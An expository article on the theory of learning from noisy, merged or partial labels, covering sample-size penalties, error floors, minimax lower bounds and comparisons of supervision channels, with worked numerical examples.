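# Fundamental limits on learning from imperfect supervision signals

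## Targets, feedback and lower bounds

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, builds a rule for predicting some quantity from examples that come with answers. These answers are often wrong or inexact, although textbook accounts usually assume they are right. An annotator may mislabel a photograph, or a reader's rating of an essay may stand in for its quality. The learner then trains on these answers, but people judge it by how well it predicts the true label or quality. The theory of learning from imperfect supervision concerns how much this mismatch worsens the learner's predictions, and whether more data of the same kind can make up for it.

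*A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2018) gives a medical example. A learner wants to predict diagnoses from symptoms as well as an expert would, but has only the records of the expert's apprentice. How closely the learner can match the expert depends on how the apprentice's diagnoses relate to the expert's.

### The terms

Each example has a description x (here, the symptoms) and a target Y, the true value people use to judge the learner (the expert's diagnosis). The learner receives n examples, each with feedback S (the apprentice's diagnosis) in place of Y. The supervision channel T specifies the probability of each feedback value given each target value. In harder cases, those probabilities also depend on x. When Y and S take finitely many values, T is a matrix with one column per target value and one row per feedback value, and every column sums to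 1.

For yes-or-no targets, the simplest imperfect channel records the wrong label with one fixed probability, the flip rate σ. Van Rooyen and Williamson also treat partial labels, where the annotator gives a set of candidates that always includes the right one. With three classes, if each wrong candidate is included independently with probability 0.2, the learner gets the right label alone 64% of the time and a useless list of all three 4% of the time.

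A loss measures how bad a prediction is. The examples below use the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The risk of a predictor is its expected loss on a new example, which under zero-one loss is the probability of a mistake. Risk always refers to Y, not S, so a predictor can reproduce the apprentice's records perfectly and still have a high risk.

Some risk can remain even when all the relevant probabilities are known exactly, because x may not determine Y. In *Learning theory from first principles*, Bach (2020) defines the Bayes risk as the risk of the best possible predictor given that knowledge. With a yes-or-no target, the best predictor picks the more likely answer at each x, so the Bayes risk is the probability of the less likely answer, averaged over x.

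In practice, learners choose from a model class, such as all rules that draw a straight line through the data, rather than from all possible predictors. The usual measure of the richness of a class of yes-or-no rules is its VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), which is the largest number k such that the rules can label some set of k points in all 2^k ways. For example, rules of the form "yes for every number below some threshold" can label a single point either way. Given two points, they can never label the smaller one no and the larger one yes, so the VC dimension is 1.

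Excess risk is a predictor's risk minus the lowest risk in a stated comparison class. Bach compares with all predictors, so he measures excess risk from the Bayes risk, and he divides it into approximation error, which comes from the limits of the learner's model class, and estimation error, which comes from having finite data. Approximation error doesn't shrink as the sample size n grows, and it doesn't depend on the feedback. Anyone who attributes a persistent error to bad labels should therefore compare with the best predictor in the learner's own class, or show that the class is rich enough to make approximation error negligible.

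A learner is consistent on a problem if its expected excess risk goes to zero as n grows. Consistency does not determine how fast this happens. Bach warns that the rate can depend on the problem even for a learner that is consistent on every problem, and that no single rate holds for all problems.

### Two channels

Suppose first that the target is one yes-or-no fact, with both answers equally likely beforehand, and that labels pass through the flip channel, where each is wrong with probability σ = 0.2, independently of the others. One label then carries 1 − h(0.2) ≈ 0.28 bits of the one bit needed to determine the target, where h(σ) = −σ log₂ σ − (1 − σ) log₂ (1 − σ).

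Four such labels aren't enough to determine the correct answer, even though 4 × 0.28 is more than 1, because the labels partly repeat one another. A majority vote over three labels is wrong about 10% of the time, and a fourth label doesn't improve on that if the learner breaks ties at random. The error keeps falling with more labels, since the majority is wrong only if the share of correct labels, which should be near 0.8, drops below one half. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, puts the probability of that at no more than 2·exp(−0.18n) for an odd number of labels n. The true probability is much smaller. With 21 labels, the bound is about 5% and the actual figure is about 0.1%.

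The merging channel takes three equally likely classes, A, B and C, and reports A as "1" and both B and C as "2". It makes no random errors, and one label carries about 0.92 bits, more than three times as much as a label from the flip channel. But repeated labels add no information, because they always match the first, and "2" is equally likely under B and C. When the label is "2", which happens two times in three, the learner has to guess between B and C and is wrong half the time. The error is therefore one third at every n.

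The flip channel therefore imposes a sample-size penalty, a factor by which imperfect feedback multiplies the number of examples needed for a given excess risk. The learner needs 21 noisy labels to reach an error of one in a thousand, when one clean label would have been enough. The merging channel imposes an error floor, a positive excess risk that remains however much feedback of the same kind the learner receives. Which of these occurs depends on whether two targets that call for different answers produce the same distribution of feedback, and cannot be predicted from the number of bits per label.

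Bayes risk also remains however much data is collected, so it is easy to mistake for a floor. In the medical case, suppose 90% of patients with a particular set of symptoms have the disease. Even with perfect records of past patients, the best prediction for the next one is wrong 10% of the time. Now suppose the apprentice's records flip the diagnosis at a rate of 0.2. The share of these patients recorded as ill is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Since this is still more than half, a majority vote over enough past patients gives the best prediction, and the risk falls to the Bayes risk of 10%. The excess risk goes to zero, so there is no floor.

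The table gives the probability of a mistake in each case, computed directly from the binomial distribution.

| Labels received (n) | Flip channel, fixed target | Merging channel | Flip channel, Bayes risk of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 33.3% | 30.8% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 33.3% | 23.4% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 33.3% | 13.3% |
| 21 | 0.1% | 33.3% | 10.7% |
| No limit | 0% | 33.3% | 10% |
| Perfect feedback, no limit | 0% | 0% | 10% |

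The last row shows how the merging channel differs from the medical case. Better labels would remove the 33.3% in the merging channel, but only a better description of the patients would reduce the 10% in the medical case. Nobody sees that row in a real project, and a flat learning curve looks much the same in both cases.

### How to read a lower bound

A claim about the lowest error any learner can reach has to concern a family of problems, because on almost any single problem some learner succeeds by luck. In the merging channel, for example, a learner that answers "B" whenever it receives a "2" makes no mistakes if the truth is B.

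The usual device is the minimax risk. For each learner, find the problem in the family on which it does worst, and then take the learner whose worst case is the least bad. A minimax lower bound is a guarantee that this number is at least so large. Spelled out: for every learner there is a problem in the family on which its risk is at least the stated amount. The problem may be a different one for each learner. For the merging channel the proof takes two lines. Let the learner answer B with probability p after seeing only "2"s, and C otherwise. It errs with probability 1 − p if the truth is B, and with probability p if the truth is C, and one of these is at least one half. (The one third in the table is lower because it averages over all three classes, including the easy one.)

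With perfect feedback the best-known result of this form is the no-free-lunch theorem. In the version of Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, the learner receives n clean yes-or-no examples from a domain with more than 2n points. For every such learner there is a problem that some rule solves without error, and on which the learner nevertheless has a risk of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The proof runs as follows:

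1. Pick 2n points, make them equally likely, and consider every possible way of labelling them.
2. A sample of n examples leaves at least half of the points unseen.
3. Fix an unseen point and pair up the labellings that differ only there. Both members of a pair produce the same sample, so the learner gives the same answer for both and is wrong for exactly one.
4. Averaged over all labellings, the learner is therefore wrong on half of the unseen points, which makes its average risk at least 1/4.
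5. The worst labelling is at least as bad as the average one. An expected risk of 1/4 then forces the risk to reach 1/8 at least one time in seven.

Hirata (2026), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, has since written out this theorem in a form that a computer can check.

This result shows only that each learner fails on at least one problem. No single problem is hard for every learner because, as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out, a learner that considers only the correct rule solves the problem on which another learner fails.

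Antos and Lugosi (1998), in *Strong Minimax Lower Bounds for Learning*, consider clean labels and a true rule that belongs to a class of VC dimension V. For n of at least V − 1, where n is the number of examples, the minimax expected error lies between (V − 1)/(2en) · (1 − 1/n) and V/n. With V = 11 and 1,000 examples, these bounds are about 0.18% and 1.1%. This 1/n rate describes the hardest problem at each n, which may change as n grows, so the error on each fixed problem may fall far faster.

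Their simplest example is a class with finitely many rules, where the learner picks any rule that agrees with all the data. Suppose there are 100 rules, and each wrong one disagrees with the truth on at least 5% of examples. A given wrong rule agrees with 500 clean examples with probability at most 0.95^500, so the chance that any wrong rule does is below one in a billion. If the class has VC dimension 6, the minimax lower bound on error at n = 500 is about 0.18%. Both figures are correct, because the lower bound comes from problems whose decisive examples lie in a region so rare that a sample of 500 tends to miss it. For a larger sample, the region must be rarer. Antos and Lugosi also give a class of infinite VC dimension in which the error falls exponentially on every fixed problem.

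They also prove a stronger kind of bound for many natural classes, including half-spaces and balls. For any sequence of learning rules, there is one fixed problem on which the error exceeds a constant times k/n for infinitely many n, where k is the number of parameters of the class. The pessimistic reading is therefore right for these classes, but it needs a separate proof.

An upper bound reverses the order of the quantifiers and states that some learner has risk at most a given value on every problem in the family. Proving it requires only one algorithm that meets the bound. When the upper and lower bounds are far apart, nobody knows whether the problem is hard or the known algorithms are poor. When they agree up to a constant factor, the question is largely settled for that family. In the clean-label case above, a known learning rule guarantees the upper bound V/n, and the lower bound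 is of the same order.

When feedback is imperfect, the learner receives S instead of Y, but the risk still refers to Y. Van Rooyen and Williamson note that the minimax risk can then only stay equal or go up, and that this alone doesn't rank one imperfect channel against another. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015), an earlier version of the work, distinguishes a penalty from a floor in minimax terms. The penalty arises if some linear operation undoes the channel, in which case the paper's upper bound keeps its rate in n and only the constant gets worse. The floor arises if two problems with no good common answer produce the same feedback, in which case the minimax excess risk stays positive.

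### Where the question came from

The comparison of channels is older than machine learning. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, took up an idea that he credits to Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. He defines an experiment as a source of observations whose distribution depends on an unknown state, so a supervision channel is an experiment. One experiment is more informative than another if, for any set of available actions and any loss function, every set of expected losses attainable with the second is also attainable with the first.

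Blackwell showed that one experiment is at least as good as another for every purpose if someone could imitate the second by adding randomness to the results of the first, without knowing the state. Clean labels meet this condition relative to flipped ones, since anyone can flip a clean label with probability 0.2. The relation also holds when the experiments are repeated, so n clean labels are at least as good as n flipped ones for every purpose.

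Many pairs of experiments have no ranking, however, because which one is better depends on what the prediction is for. Blackwell worked out a sampling problem in which two of the four available schemes are generally not comparable. The same happens with the classes A, B and C when the merging channel is compared with a noisy channel that reports the right class 80% of the time and each wrong class 10% of the time. The merged label always shows whether the class is A, which the noisy label sometimes gets wrong, but it is useless for telling B from C, where the noisy label helps.

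*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) was the first study of label noise in learning theory, according to *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998). Its running example is a customs official who learns to recognize smugglers on sight during a training period in which colleagues search every traveller. The official wants to be 98% sure of learning a rule that is right at least 80% of the time. If the searches never err and one of the official's 1,000 candidate rules is correct, 55 searches are enough, and the official can choose any rule that fits all of them.

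But a search can give the wrong verdict, as when a colleague overlooks a smuggler's stash or somebody hides contraband in an innocent person's bag. A single error can leave no rule that fits all the data, and then the method fails. Angluin and Laird modelled such errors as labels flipped independently at a rate σ below one half. At exactly one half the labels carry no information, and above it they fit the opposite of the truth better than the truth. Instead of requiring a rule with no disagreements, they picked the one with the fewest. The official then needs more searches, but the number that suffices grows only polynomially in 1/(1 − 2σ). They also report Laird's result that an infinite class can be learned from finitely many flipped labels exactly when it can be learned from clean ones, which is when its VC dimension is finite.

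## Label noise that slows learning but does not stop it

Angluin and Laird showed that extra labels can make up for random flips, and later work established how many more are needed. In the standard cases, flips at rate σ multiply the necessary sample size by about 1/(1 − 2σ)², which is 2.8 when 20% of labels are wrong and 100 when 45% are. Proving this requires a lower bound that holds for every learner and an algorithm that comes close to it.

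### How much of a difference survives a channel

A learner can choose between two accounts of the world, P and Q, only if they lead to different observations. The usual measure of how different they are is total variation distance (TV), the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one event. It is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if a single observation settles the question. Write T(P) for the distribution of the feedback when the true labels follow P. The data processing inequality is then

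TV(T(P), T(Q)) ≤ TV(P, Q).

This is why noisy labels can't lower the minimax risk. The inequality can't be used to rank channels, because it is the same for a channel that never errs and for one that replaces each label with the result of a coin toss.

A stronger version bounds the shrinkage by the contraction coefficient of T, which is the largest ratio of TV(T(P), T(Q)) to TV(P, Q) over all pairs P and Q. This is Dobrushin's coefficient, which van Rooyen and Williamson call the clarity of the channel. It is easy to compute because it equals the largest total variation between two columns of T, a result of Dobrushin's that Polyanskiy and Wu (2015) report in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*. The flip channel has columns (1 − σ, σ) and (σ, 1 − σ), so its coefficient is 1 − 2σ for σ below one half. With σ = 0.2, at most 60% of the total variation between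 any two distributions survives.

A low coefficient shows that a channel is bad, but a channel with a high coefficient can still be harmful, because the coefficient describes only the two targets that the channel keeps furthest apart. The merging channel, for example, has a coefficient of 1 because it separates A from B perfectly, yet it leaves an error floor between B and C.

### From two targets to every learner

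Le Cam's method, named after the statistician Lucien Le Cam, turns a distance between two distributions into a bound on every learner's risk. Take a group of patients with identical symptoms, of whom either 55% or 45% have a disease. The best prediction is "ill" in one case and "well" in the other, and the wrong prediction has an excess risk of 0.1. The argument runs as follows:

1. Choose two problems on which no single prediction does well. Their separation ρ is the smallest possible sum of a prediction's excess risks on the two. For the patients, ρ = 0.1.
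2. A learner's risk on the worse of the two problems is at least its average risk over both.
3. Use the learner to guess which problem is the real one. If its prediction has an excess risk below ρ/2 on one problem, guess that problem. This can't happen for both, since the two excess risks add up to at least ρ. If it happens for neither, count the guess as wrong. Every wrong guess then goes with an excess risk of at least ρ/2.
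4. When the two problems are equally likely, even the best guesser errs with probability ½(1 − TVₙ), where TVₙ is the total variation between the two distributions of the whole sample of n labels.
5. Every learner therefore has an excess risk of at least (ρ/4)(1 − TVₙ) on one of the two problems.

The bound holds for any learner, however much computation it uses. To make it strong, we need ρ to be as large as possible while TVₙ stays well below 1. Van Rooyen and Williamson use the simplest available inequality, that TVₙ is at most n times the total variation for one observation. If that total variation is at most 1/(2n), then TVₙ is at most 1/2 and the bound is ρ/8.

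When each label is flipped with probability σ, the noise shrinks the total variation of one observation by the contraction coefficient, 1 − 2σ. In this bound, n noisy labels are therefore equivalent to at most (1 − 2σ)n clean ones, and a lower bound of C/√n for the clean problem becomes C/√((1 − 2σ)n).

### Undoing the flips on average

For the upper bound, van Rooyen and Williamson generalise a method that Natarajan and colleagues had introduced for label noise in 2013. It works for any known channel that has a linear inverse. (Unknown flip rates raise a separate difficulty.) Code the two labels as +1 and −1, and write ℓ(y, a) for the loss of prediction a when the true label is y. For symmetric flips, the corrected loss of a recorded label s is

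ℓ_R(s, a) = [(1 − σ)·ℓ(s, a) − σ·ℓ(−s, a)] / (1 − 2σ).

The corrected loss, averaged over the label flips, equals the true loss ℓ(y, a). With zero-one loss and a flip rate of σ = 0.2, the corrected loss is 4/3 when a prediction disagrees with the recorded label and −1/3 when it agrees. A correct prediction agrees 80% of the time, so its average loss is 0.8 × (−1/3) + 0.2 × 4/3 = 0. A wrong prediction agrees 20% of the time, so its average loss is 0.2 × (−1/3) + 0.8 × 4/3 = 1.

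The inverse of the flip matrix can correct only averages over the noisy labels. It has negative entries, so it isn't a channel and can't be used to repair individual labels. This is why the learner needs more data.

The same construction covers flip rates that differ between the two classes. If the apprentice records 30% of ill patients as healthy and 10% of healthy patients as ill, the denominator becomes 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.6, the same as for symmetric flips at 0.2. The inverse exists unless the two rates add to exactly 1, but the merging channel has no inverse. Van Rooyen and Williamson also derive corrected losses for partial labels and for samples in which some labels are missing.

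For zero-one loss and symmetric flips at rate σ, the corrected loss is (ℓ − σ)/(1 − 2σ), a shifted and stretched copy of the ordinary loss. The rule with the lowest corrected loss is therefore the rule with the fewest disagreements, and the learner can find it without knowing σ. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) explains why this works when one rule in a finite class is right. The correct rule disagrees with a share σ of the labels, while a rule with a true risk of ε disagrees with a share σ + ε(1 − 2σ). At σ = 0.2, a rule that is wrong 5% of the time disagrees with 23% of the labels instead of 20%. Once the sample is large enough to show differences of that size, any rule that disagrees with fewer sample labels than the correct one has a true risk below ε, which is good enough. At σ = 0.45, the rule that is wrong 5% of the time disagrees with 45.5% of the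 labels instead of 45%, and the learner needs far more labels to see the difference.

This guarantee applies to a learner that finds the minimum. Some popular algorithms minimise an easier loss instead and can fail under the same noise.

Van Rooyen and Williamson show that a learner that picks the rule with the lowest average corrected loss on n labels, from a class of M rules, has an expected excess risk of at most B·√(2 ln M / n). B is the largest absolute value of the corrected loss. For zero-one loss, B is 1 with clean labels and (1 − σ)/(1 − 2σ) when labels are flipped with probability σ. With 1,000 rules and 10,000 labels, the bound is 3.7% for clean labels and 5.0% when σ is 0.2.

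### The gap between the bounds

Compared with learning from clean labels, the flips raise van Rooyen and Williamson's lower bound by a factor of 1/√(1 − 2σ) and their upper bound by a factor of (1 − σ)/(1 − 2σ). The two factors differ by only 3% at σ = 0.2. At σ = 0.45 the upper bound's factor is 1.7 times the lower bound's, and this ratio grows without limit as σ approaches one half. Van Rooyen and Williamson say they don't know whether the upper or the lower bounding technique causes the gap.

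For symmetric flips, the lower bound is too weak. In the earlier example, either 55% or 45% of patients are ill. After flips at a rate of 0.4, either 51% or 49% are recorded as ill, so the gap is a fifth of what it was. Telling 51% from 49% takes about 25 times as large a sample as telling 55% from 45%, but the bound implies only 5 times. The bound is weak because its proof multiplies the total variation of one label by n. The total variation between samples of this kind grows roughly with √n, so the proof greatly overestimates the learner's evidence.

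Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence avoids this. It is the average, under one account, of the log ratio of the probabilities the two accounts assign to an observation. The divergences of independent labels add exactly, and Pinsker's inequality converts their sum into a bound on total variation: TVₙ ≤ √(n·KL/2), where KL is the divergence of one label in natural logarithms. For the patients, the divergence is 0.0201 for a clean label and 0.0008 for a label flipped at a rate of 0.4. Le Cam's argument then shows that any learner with up to about 25 clean labels, or up to about 625 noisy ones, has an excess risk of at least ρ/8, or 1.25%.

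The factor of 25 holds beyond this example. Dobrushin's coefficient is an upper bound on the contraction coefficient of every f-divergence, a family of measures of difference that includes total variation and KL, so van Rooyen and Williamson could use it for all of them. The coefficient for a particular f-divergence is typically smaller than this bound. Polyanskiy and Wu give the KL coefficient of the flip channel as (1 − 2σ)², a result they trace to Ahlswede and Gács, compared with 1 − 2σ for total variation. Using KL instead of total variation, a lower bound of C/√n for clean labels becomes C/((1 − 2σ)√n) for noisy ones, which takes 1/(1 − 2σ)² times as many labels to reach the same value.

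Analyzing the corrected loss leads to the same factor. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the sampling error of an average using the range of its values, and the number of examples needed grows with the square of that range. Clean zero-one loss has a range of 1. The corrected loss runs from −σ/(1 − 2σ) to (1 − σ)/(1 − 2σ), so its range is 1/(1 − 2σ). For σ = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.45, the range is 5/3, 5 and 10, and its square is 2.8, 25 and 100. The factor B understated the effect of the noise because it measures the largest absolute value of the loss instead of its range.

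The difference affects which labels are the better buy. Suppose a clean label costs eight times as much as a label with a flip rate of 0.4. By Dobrushin's coefficient, a clean label is worth only five noisy ones, so the noisy labels are the better buy. By the factor of 25, the clean labels are. Van Rooyen and Williamson offer a purchasing rule from each of their bounds. At these prices, the lower-bound rule favours the noisy labels, while the upper-bound rule narrowly favours the clean ones.

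### When the true rule makes no mistakes

So far the target was partly random, and excess risk fell as 1/√n. If some rule in the class predicts the target perfectly, learning from clean labels is faster, with an error of order d/n for a class of VC dimension d. KL divergence is not directly useful here, because a single clean label can rule out one of the two hypotheses being compared, which makes the divergence between their clean-label distributions infinite.

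Suppose a rare group of patients makes up a share ε of the population, all of them have the same true diagnosis, and only that diagnosis remains to be learned. With clean records, the learner needs to see just one of these patients, and the chance of seeing none in n records falls as about e^(−εn). With flipped records, it has to take a majority vote among those it sees, and the chance of a wrong vote falls as about e^(−εHn), up to slower-changing factors, where H = 1 − 2√(σ(1 − σ)). For high confidence, the sample must therefore be 1/H times as large, which is 5 times at a flip rate of σ = 0.2. Since 1/H lies between 1/(1 − 2σ)² and 2/(1 − 2σ)² at every flip rate, 1/(1 − 2σ)² gives the right order but not the exact constant.

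The introduction's example of learning a single yes-or-no fact is an extreme case. One clean label was enough there, compared with 21 noisy ones, and a smaller permitted error would have increased only the number of noisy labels needed. The formula for the penalty makes sense only where learning from clean labels also requires a sizeable sample.

*Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) extends the lower bound to every class of VC dimension d, for large d. To have a risk of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, a learner needs a number of labels of order at least

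(d + log(1/δ)) / ((1 − 2σ)²ε).

The theorem is about learners that can access quantum versions of the examples. Measuring a quantum example yields an ordinary noisy example, so an ordinary learner can't do better than a quantum one.

Van Rooyen and Williamson prove that a learner with a 1/n rate on clean labels keeps that rate when labels are flipped, if the class is finite and contains the perfect rule. For symmetric flips, the constant in the condition guaranteeing this rate grows by a factor of exactly 1/(1 − 2σ)². They also note that learning a perfect rule from flipped labels is a case of learning with a margin, where the probability of the more common label stays at least a fixed distance above one half at every x. *Risk bounds for statistical learning* gives a lower bound for that setting that holds for any class of finite VC dimension and in some cases matches the upper bound up to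 a constant.

All this assumes that every example has the same flip rate. If the rate varies and is close to one half for some examples, the power of ε can change as well, as in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (2026).

### Counting bits

Gentile and Helmbold (1998), in *Improved Lower Bounds for Learning from Noisy Examples*, derive the penalty differently. To find the true rule, a learner must get a certain number of bits about it from the sample. Dividing that number by the bits each label supplies gives a lower bound on the sample size n.

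The numerator comes from Fano's inequality. Suppose there are N equally likely rules, so different from one another that any prediction within ε of one is further than ε from all the others. A learner that gets within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ has then in effect named the right rule, and it must have acquired at least

(1 − δ)·log₂(N − 1) − 1

bits. For the denominator, a label supplies the entropy of the recorded label minus the entropy of the noise, h(σ).

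Gentile and Helmbold apply this to rules that answer "yes" on a union of intervals. In a small version of their construction, a line is divided into 20 stretches of 50 pieces each, and each rule answers "yes" on one piece per stretch, or 2% of the line. By a counting argument, there is a set of more than 2⁴⁴ such rules in which any two differ on at least 2% of the line. To get within 1% of the truth with 95% confidence, a learner needs about 41 bits. A clean label provides at most h(0.02) ≈ 0.141 bits, so the learner needs at least about 290 labels. If labels are flipped at a rate of 0.2, 21.2% of the recorded labels are "yes", each label provides at most h(0.212) − h(0.2) ≈ 0.023 bits, and the lower bound rises to about 1,750 labels.

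The bound has grown by a factor of 6 and not 2.8. A clean "yes" is rare and very informative, since it shows the learner one of the right pieces. After the flips, more than nine in ten of the recorded "yes" labels are false. The smaller ε is, the worse this gets. For unions of intervals, and also for half-spaces and boxes, Gentile and Helmbold prove that a learner needs on the order of

d·log(1/ε) / ((1 − 2σ)²ε)

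labels if σ stays away from zero, where clean labels need only d/ε. They also show that disagreement minimisation matches this order for small ε, at least if the learner knows how the examples x are distributed. In these classes, then, the penalty itself grows slowly as the permitted error shrinks. It still isn't a floor.

The table lists the factor by which label flips multiply the required sample size under each calculation. The bottom row assumes labels that would each carry one full bit if clean.

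| Calculation | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation, 1/(1 − 2σ) | 1.7 | 5 | 10 |
| KL divergence, or squared range of the corrected loss, 1/(1 − 2σ)² | 2.8 | 25 | 100 |
| Rare group with a perfect rule, 1/H | 5 | 49 | 200 |
| Bits per label, 1/(1 − h(σ)) | 3.6 | 34 | 138 |

The total variation row gives a valid but weak lower bound, as the example of the patients showed. The other three rows differ by at most a factor of 2, and all grow like 1/(1 − 2σ)² as σ approaches one half.

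Nokleby and Beirami (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Bayes Risk Lower Bounds for Realizable Models*, use a newer way of counting bits and conclude that even moderate label noise has little effect on learning rates, which seems to conflict with the table. They average over a known distribution of true rules instead of taking the worst case. They show that the information lost to noise equals the learner's remaining uncertainty, after seeing the whole sample, about which labels are wrong. If a class is learnable from noisy labels, they expect this uncertainty to vanish, since a learner that knows the rule can spot the errors.

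For a threshold on a line, one of their own examples, the loss levels off at some positive number of bits instead of vanishing, because however large n is, a handful of examples lie so close to the threshold that nobody can tell whether their labels are right. In their bound for this problem, the lowest possible risk doubles with each bit lost, so a hundredfold increase in risk corresponds to a loss of less than seven bits, from a total that keeps growing with log n. Their claim about the order of the rate is right, but it does not rule out needing 100 times as many examples.

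### Why channels have no single ranking

Flip channels with different rates can always be ranked. For example, flipping each label again with probability one third raises a flip rate of 0.2 to 0.4, so by Blackwell's criterion the cleaner labels are at least as good for any loss. In matrix form, channel T₁ is a garbling of channel T₂ if T₁ = G·T₂ for some channel G. The converse, which is the harder half of Blackwell's theorem, is that such a G exists whenever T₂ is at least as good as T₁ for every loss.

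Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, give a simple pair that cannot be ordered. In terms of diagnoses, apprentice 1 records 10% of ill patients as healthy and makes no other errors, while apprentice 2 records 10% of healthy patients as ill and makes no other errors. Imitating apprentice 2 from apprentice 1's records would require labeling every ill patient "ill". Since apprentice 1 may record an ill patient as either ill or healthy, both records would have to be changed to "ill", which would label every healthy patient ill too.

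Which apprentice is better depends on the loss from each kind of error. Suppose half the patients are ill, an untreated illness has a loss of 5, and a needless treatment has a loss of 1. With apprentice 1's records, the best policy is to treat the patients recorded as ill, which gives an average loss of 0.25 per patient. The same policy with apprentice 2's records gives 0.05. Swapping the two losses reverses the ranking. Dobrushin's coefficient is 0.9 for both apprentices, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

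Counting bits instead doesn't help, because a channel can carry more information about the target and still be less useful for a particular bet. Rauh and colleagues construct two channels for a three-valued target, one of which carries at least as much information as the other however often each value occurs. The less informative channel never distinguishes two of the three values. Yet one bet on the target pays 1/2 on average with this channel and only 3/8 with the more informative one. Most of the information that the more informative channel adds concerns a value on which the bet never pays.

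Some pairs of channels that cannot be ranked on a single observation can be ranked on many. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2019) shows that, for a yes-or-no target and leaving aside borderline cases, enough repeated observations from one channel beat the same number from another for every purpose exactly when the first has higher Rényi divergences, a one-parameter family of measures that includes KL. The two apprentices still cannot be ranked. However many times apprentice 1 examines an ill patient, every answer can be "well", which is also the only answer a healthy patient ever gets, so the argument against imitation still holds.

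A looser ordering, which goes back to Shannon, ranks more pairs of channels. *Shannon's comparison of channels characterized by optimal decision making* (2019) describes it as allowing recoding of the input before the channel as well as garbling after it. Under this ordering the apprentices are equivalent, since swapping the names of the two conditions turns one into the other. A learner usually can't recode the input the way an engineer designing a transmission can, because the apprentice examines the patient as he or she is.

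The remaining option is to choose the loss before comparing channels. *Transitions, Losses, and Re-parameterizations* (2018) defines a version of Dobrushin's coefficient for each value of a cost parameter c, which sets the weight of one kind of mistake relative to the other. Which channel ranks best by this coefficient depends on c.

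## Feedback that cannot tell two targets apart

The merging channel has an error floor because B and C produce the same feedback. The same argument applies to annotators of unknown quality and to deliberately corrupted data.

### The two-target argument

A "problem" here means a target together with a supervision channel and a distribution of examples. The argument has four premises:

1. The learner has to handle two problems, P and Q, and doesn't know which of them it faces.
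2. P and Q produce the same distribution of observations, that is, of x and S together.
3. No predictor does well on both. Whichever one the learner picks, its excess risks on P and Q add up to at least some ρ > 0.
4. The learner's score is its expected excess risk on the worse of the two problems.

By premise 2, a sample of n observations has the same distribution under P and Q. The learner sees only this sample, so its choice of predictor also has the same distribution under both, even if it chooses at random. By premise 3, any predictor's excess risks on the two problems add up to at least ρ, so the learner's expected excess risks do too. Therefore, for every n, its expected excess risk is at least ρ/2 on at least one of the two problems.

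Le Cam's method with TVₙ = 0 gives only ρ/4 because it turns predictions into guesses, a step this argument doesn't need. For B and C in the merging channel, ρ is 1, so this argument gives the floor of one half stated in the introduction.

Any remedy for a floor has to make one of the premises false.

| Remedy | Premise it makes false | In the merging channel |
|---|---|---|
| More labels of the same kind | None | The worst-case error stays at one half |
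| Knowledge that rules out P or Q | 1 | C never occurs in this collection |
| Another kind of feedback, or some clean labels | 2 | A second annotator can tell B from C |
| A different loss or form of answer | 3 | "B or C" counts as a correct answer |
| Known odds of P against Q | 4 | If B is the truth nine times in ten, answering "B" is wrong one time in ten |

The remedy in the last row lowers the error, but more labels still don't reduce it further. Knowledge that rules out a problem is usually the easiest remedy, but also the riskiest. P and Q fit the data equally well, so if that knowledge is wrong, no amount of the same data will reveal the mistake.

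### Partial and merged labels

*Learnability with Indirect Supervision Signals* (Wang, Ning and Roth, 2020) turns premise 2 into a condition that one can check label by label. The learner needs to know only a set of candidate channels that includes the true one. For an example x, Dᵢ(x) is the set of feedback distributions that label i could produce under some candidate channel. Separation holds if the KL divergence from any member of Dᵢ(x) to any member of Dⱼ(x) is at least some γ > 0. This must hold at every x, for every label i that can be true there and every other label j that some rule in the model class could predict there.

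The guarantee assumes that some rule in the class makes no mistakes and that neither the class nor the set of candidates is too rich, in a sense close to finite VC dimension. The learner picks the rule and the candidate channel that together make the observed feedback most probable. Its risk then goes to zero, at a rate of order √(d·log n / n)/γ, where d measures the richness. (The rate also assumes a bounded loss, which can fail if some candidate gives a feedback value probability zero.)

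Separation can hold even when the channel has no linear inverse. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the feedback has two values and the target has three. Suppose that a test comes back positive in 10% of mild cases of a disease, 50% of moderate cases and 90% of severe cases. No matrix inverts this channel, so van Rooyen and Williamson's corrected loss isn't available. But if x determines the severity, about 10%, 50% or 90% of the patients with a given x test positive, and the learner can infer the severity from that rate. The separation γ is about 0.37.

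This depends on the assumption that x determines the target. A group that is half mild and half severe has the same 50% rate of positive tests as a group of moderate cases. For the mixed group, "moderate" is always wrong, while "mild" is right half the time. A learner that can't tell the groups apart minimizes its worst-case excess risk by answering "moderate" two-thirds of the time. Its excess risk is then one third for either group, at any sample size. Wang and colleagues restrict their theorem to targets without randomness and leave the general case open.

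The merging channel fails the condition even when the learner knows it exactly, because B and C produce the same distribution. Wang and colleagues prove a partial converse, that when the condition fails, some combination of candidate channels and distributions of x makes learning arbitrarily hard. The two-target argument gives a stronger conclusion if two labels can produce exactly the same distribution of feedback at some x. Wang and colleagues define learnability over every distribution of examples, including one that always presents this x, and there every learner is wrong with probability at least one half under one of the two labels. If the sets of feedback distributions that the two labels can produce come arbitrarily close without meeting, no single sample size is enough for all the candidates.

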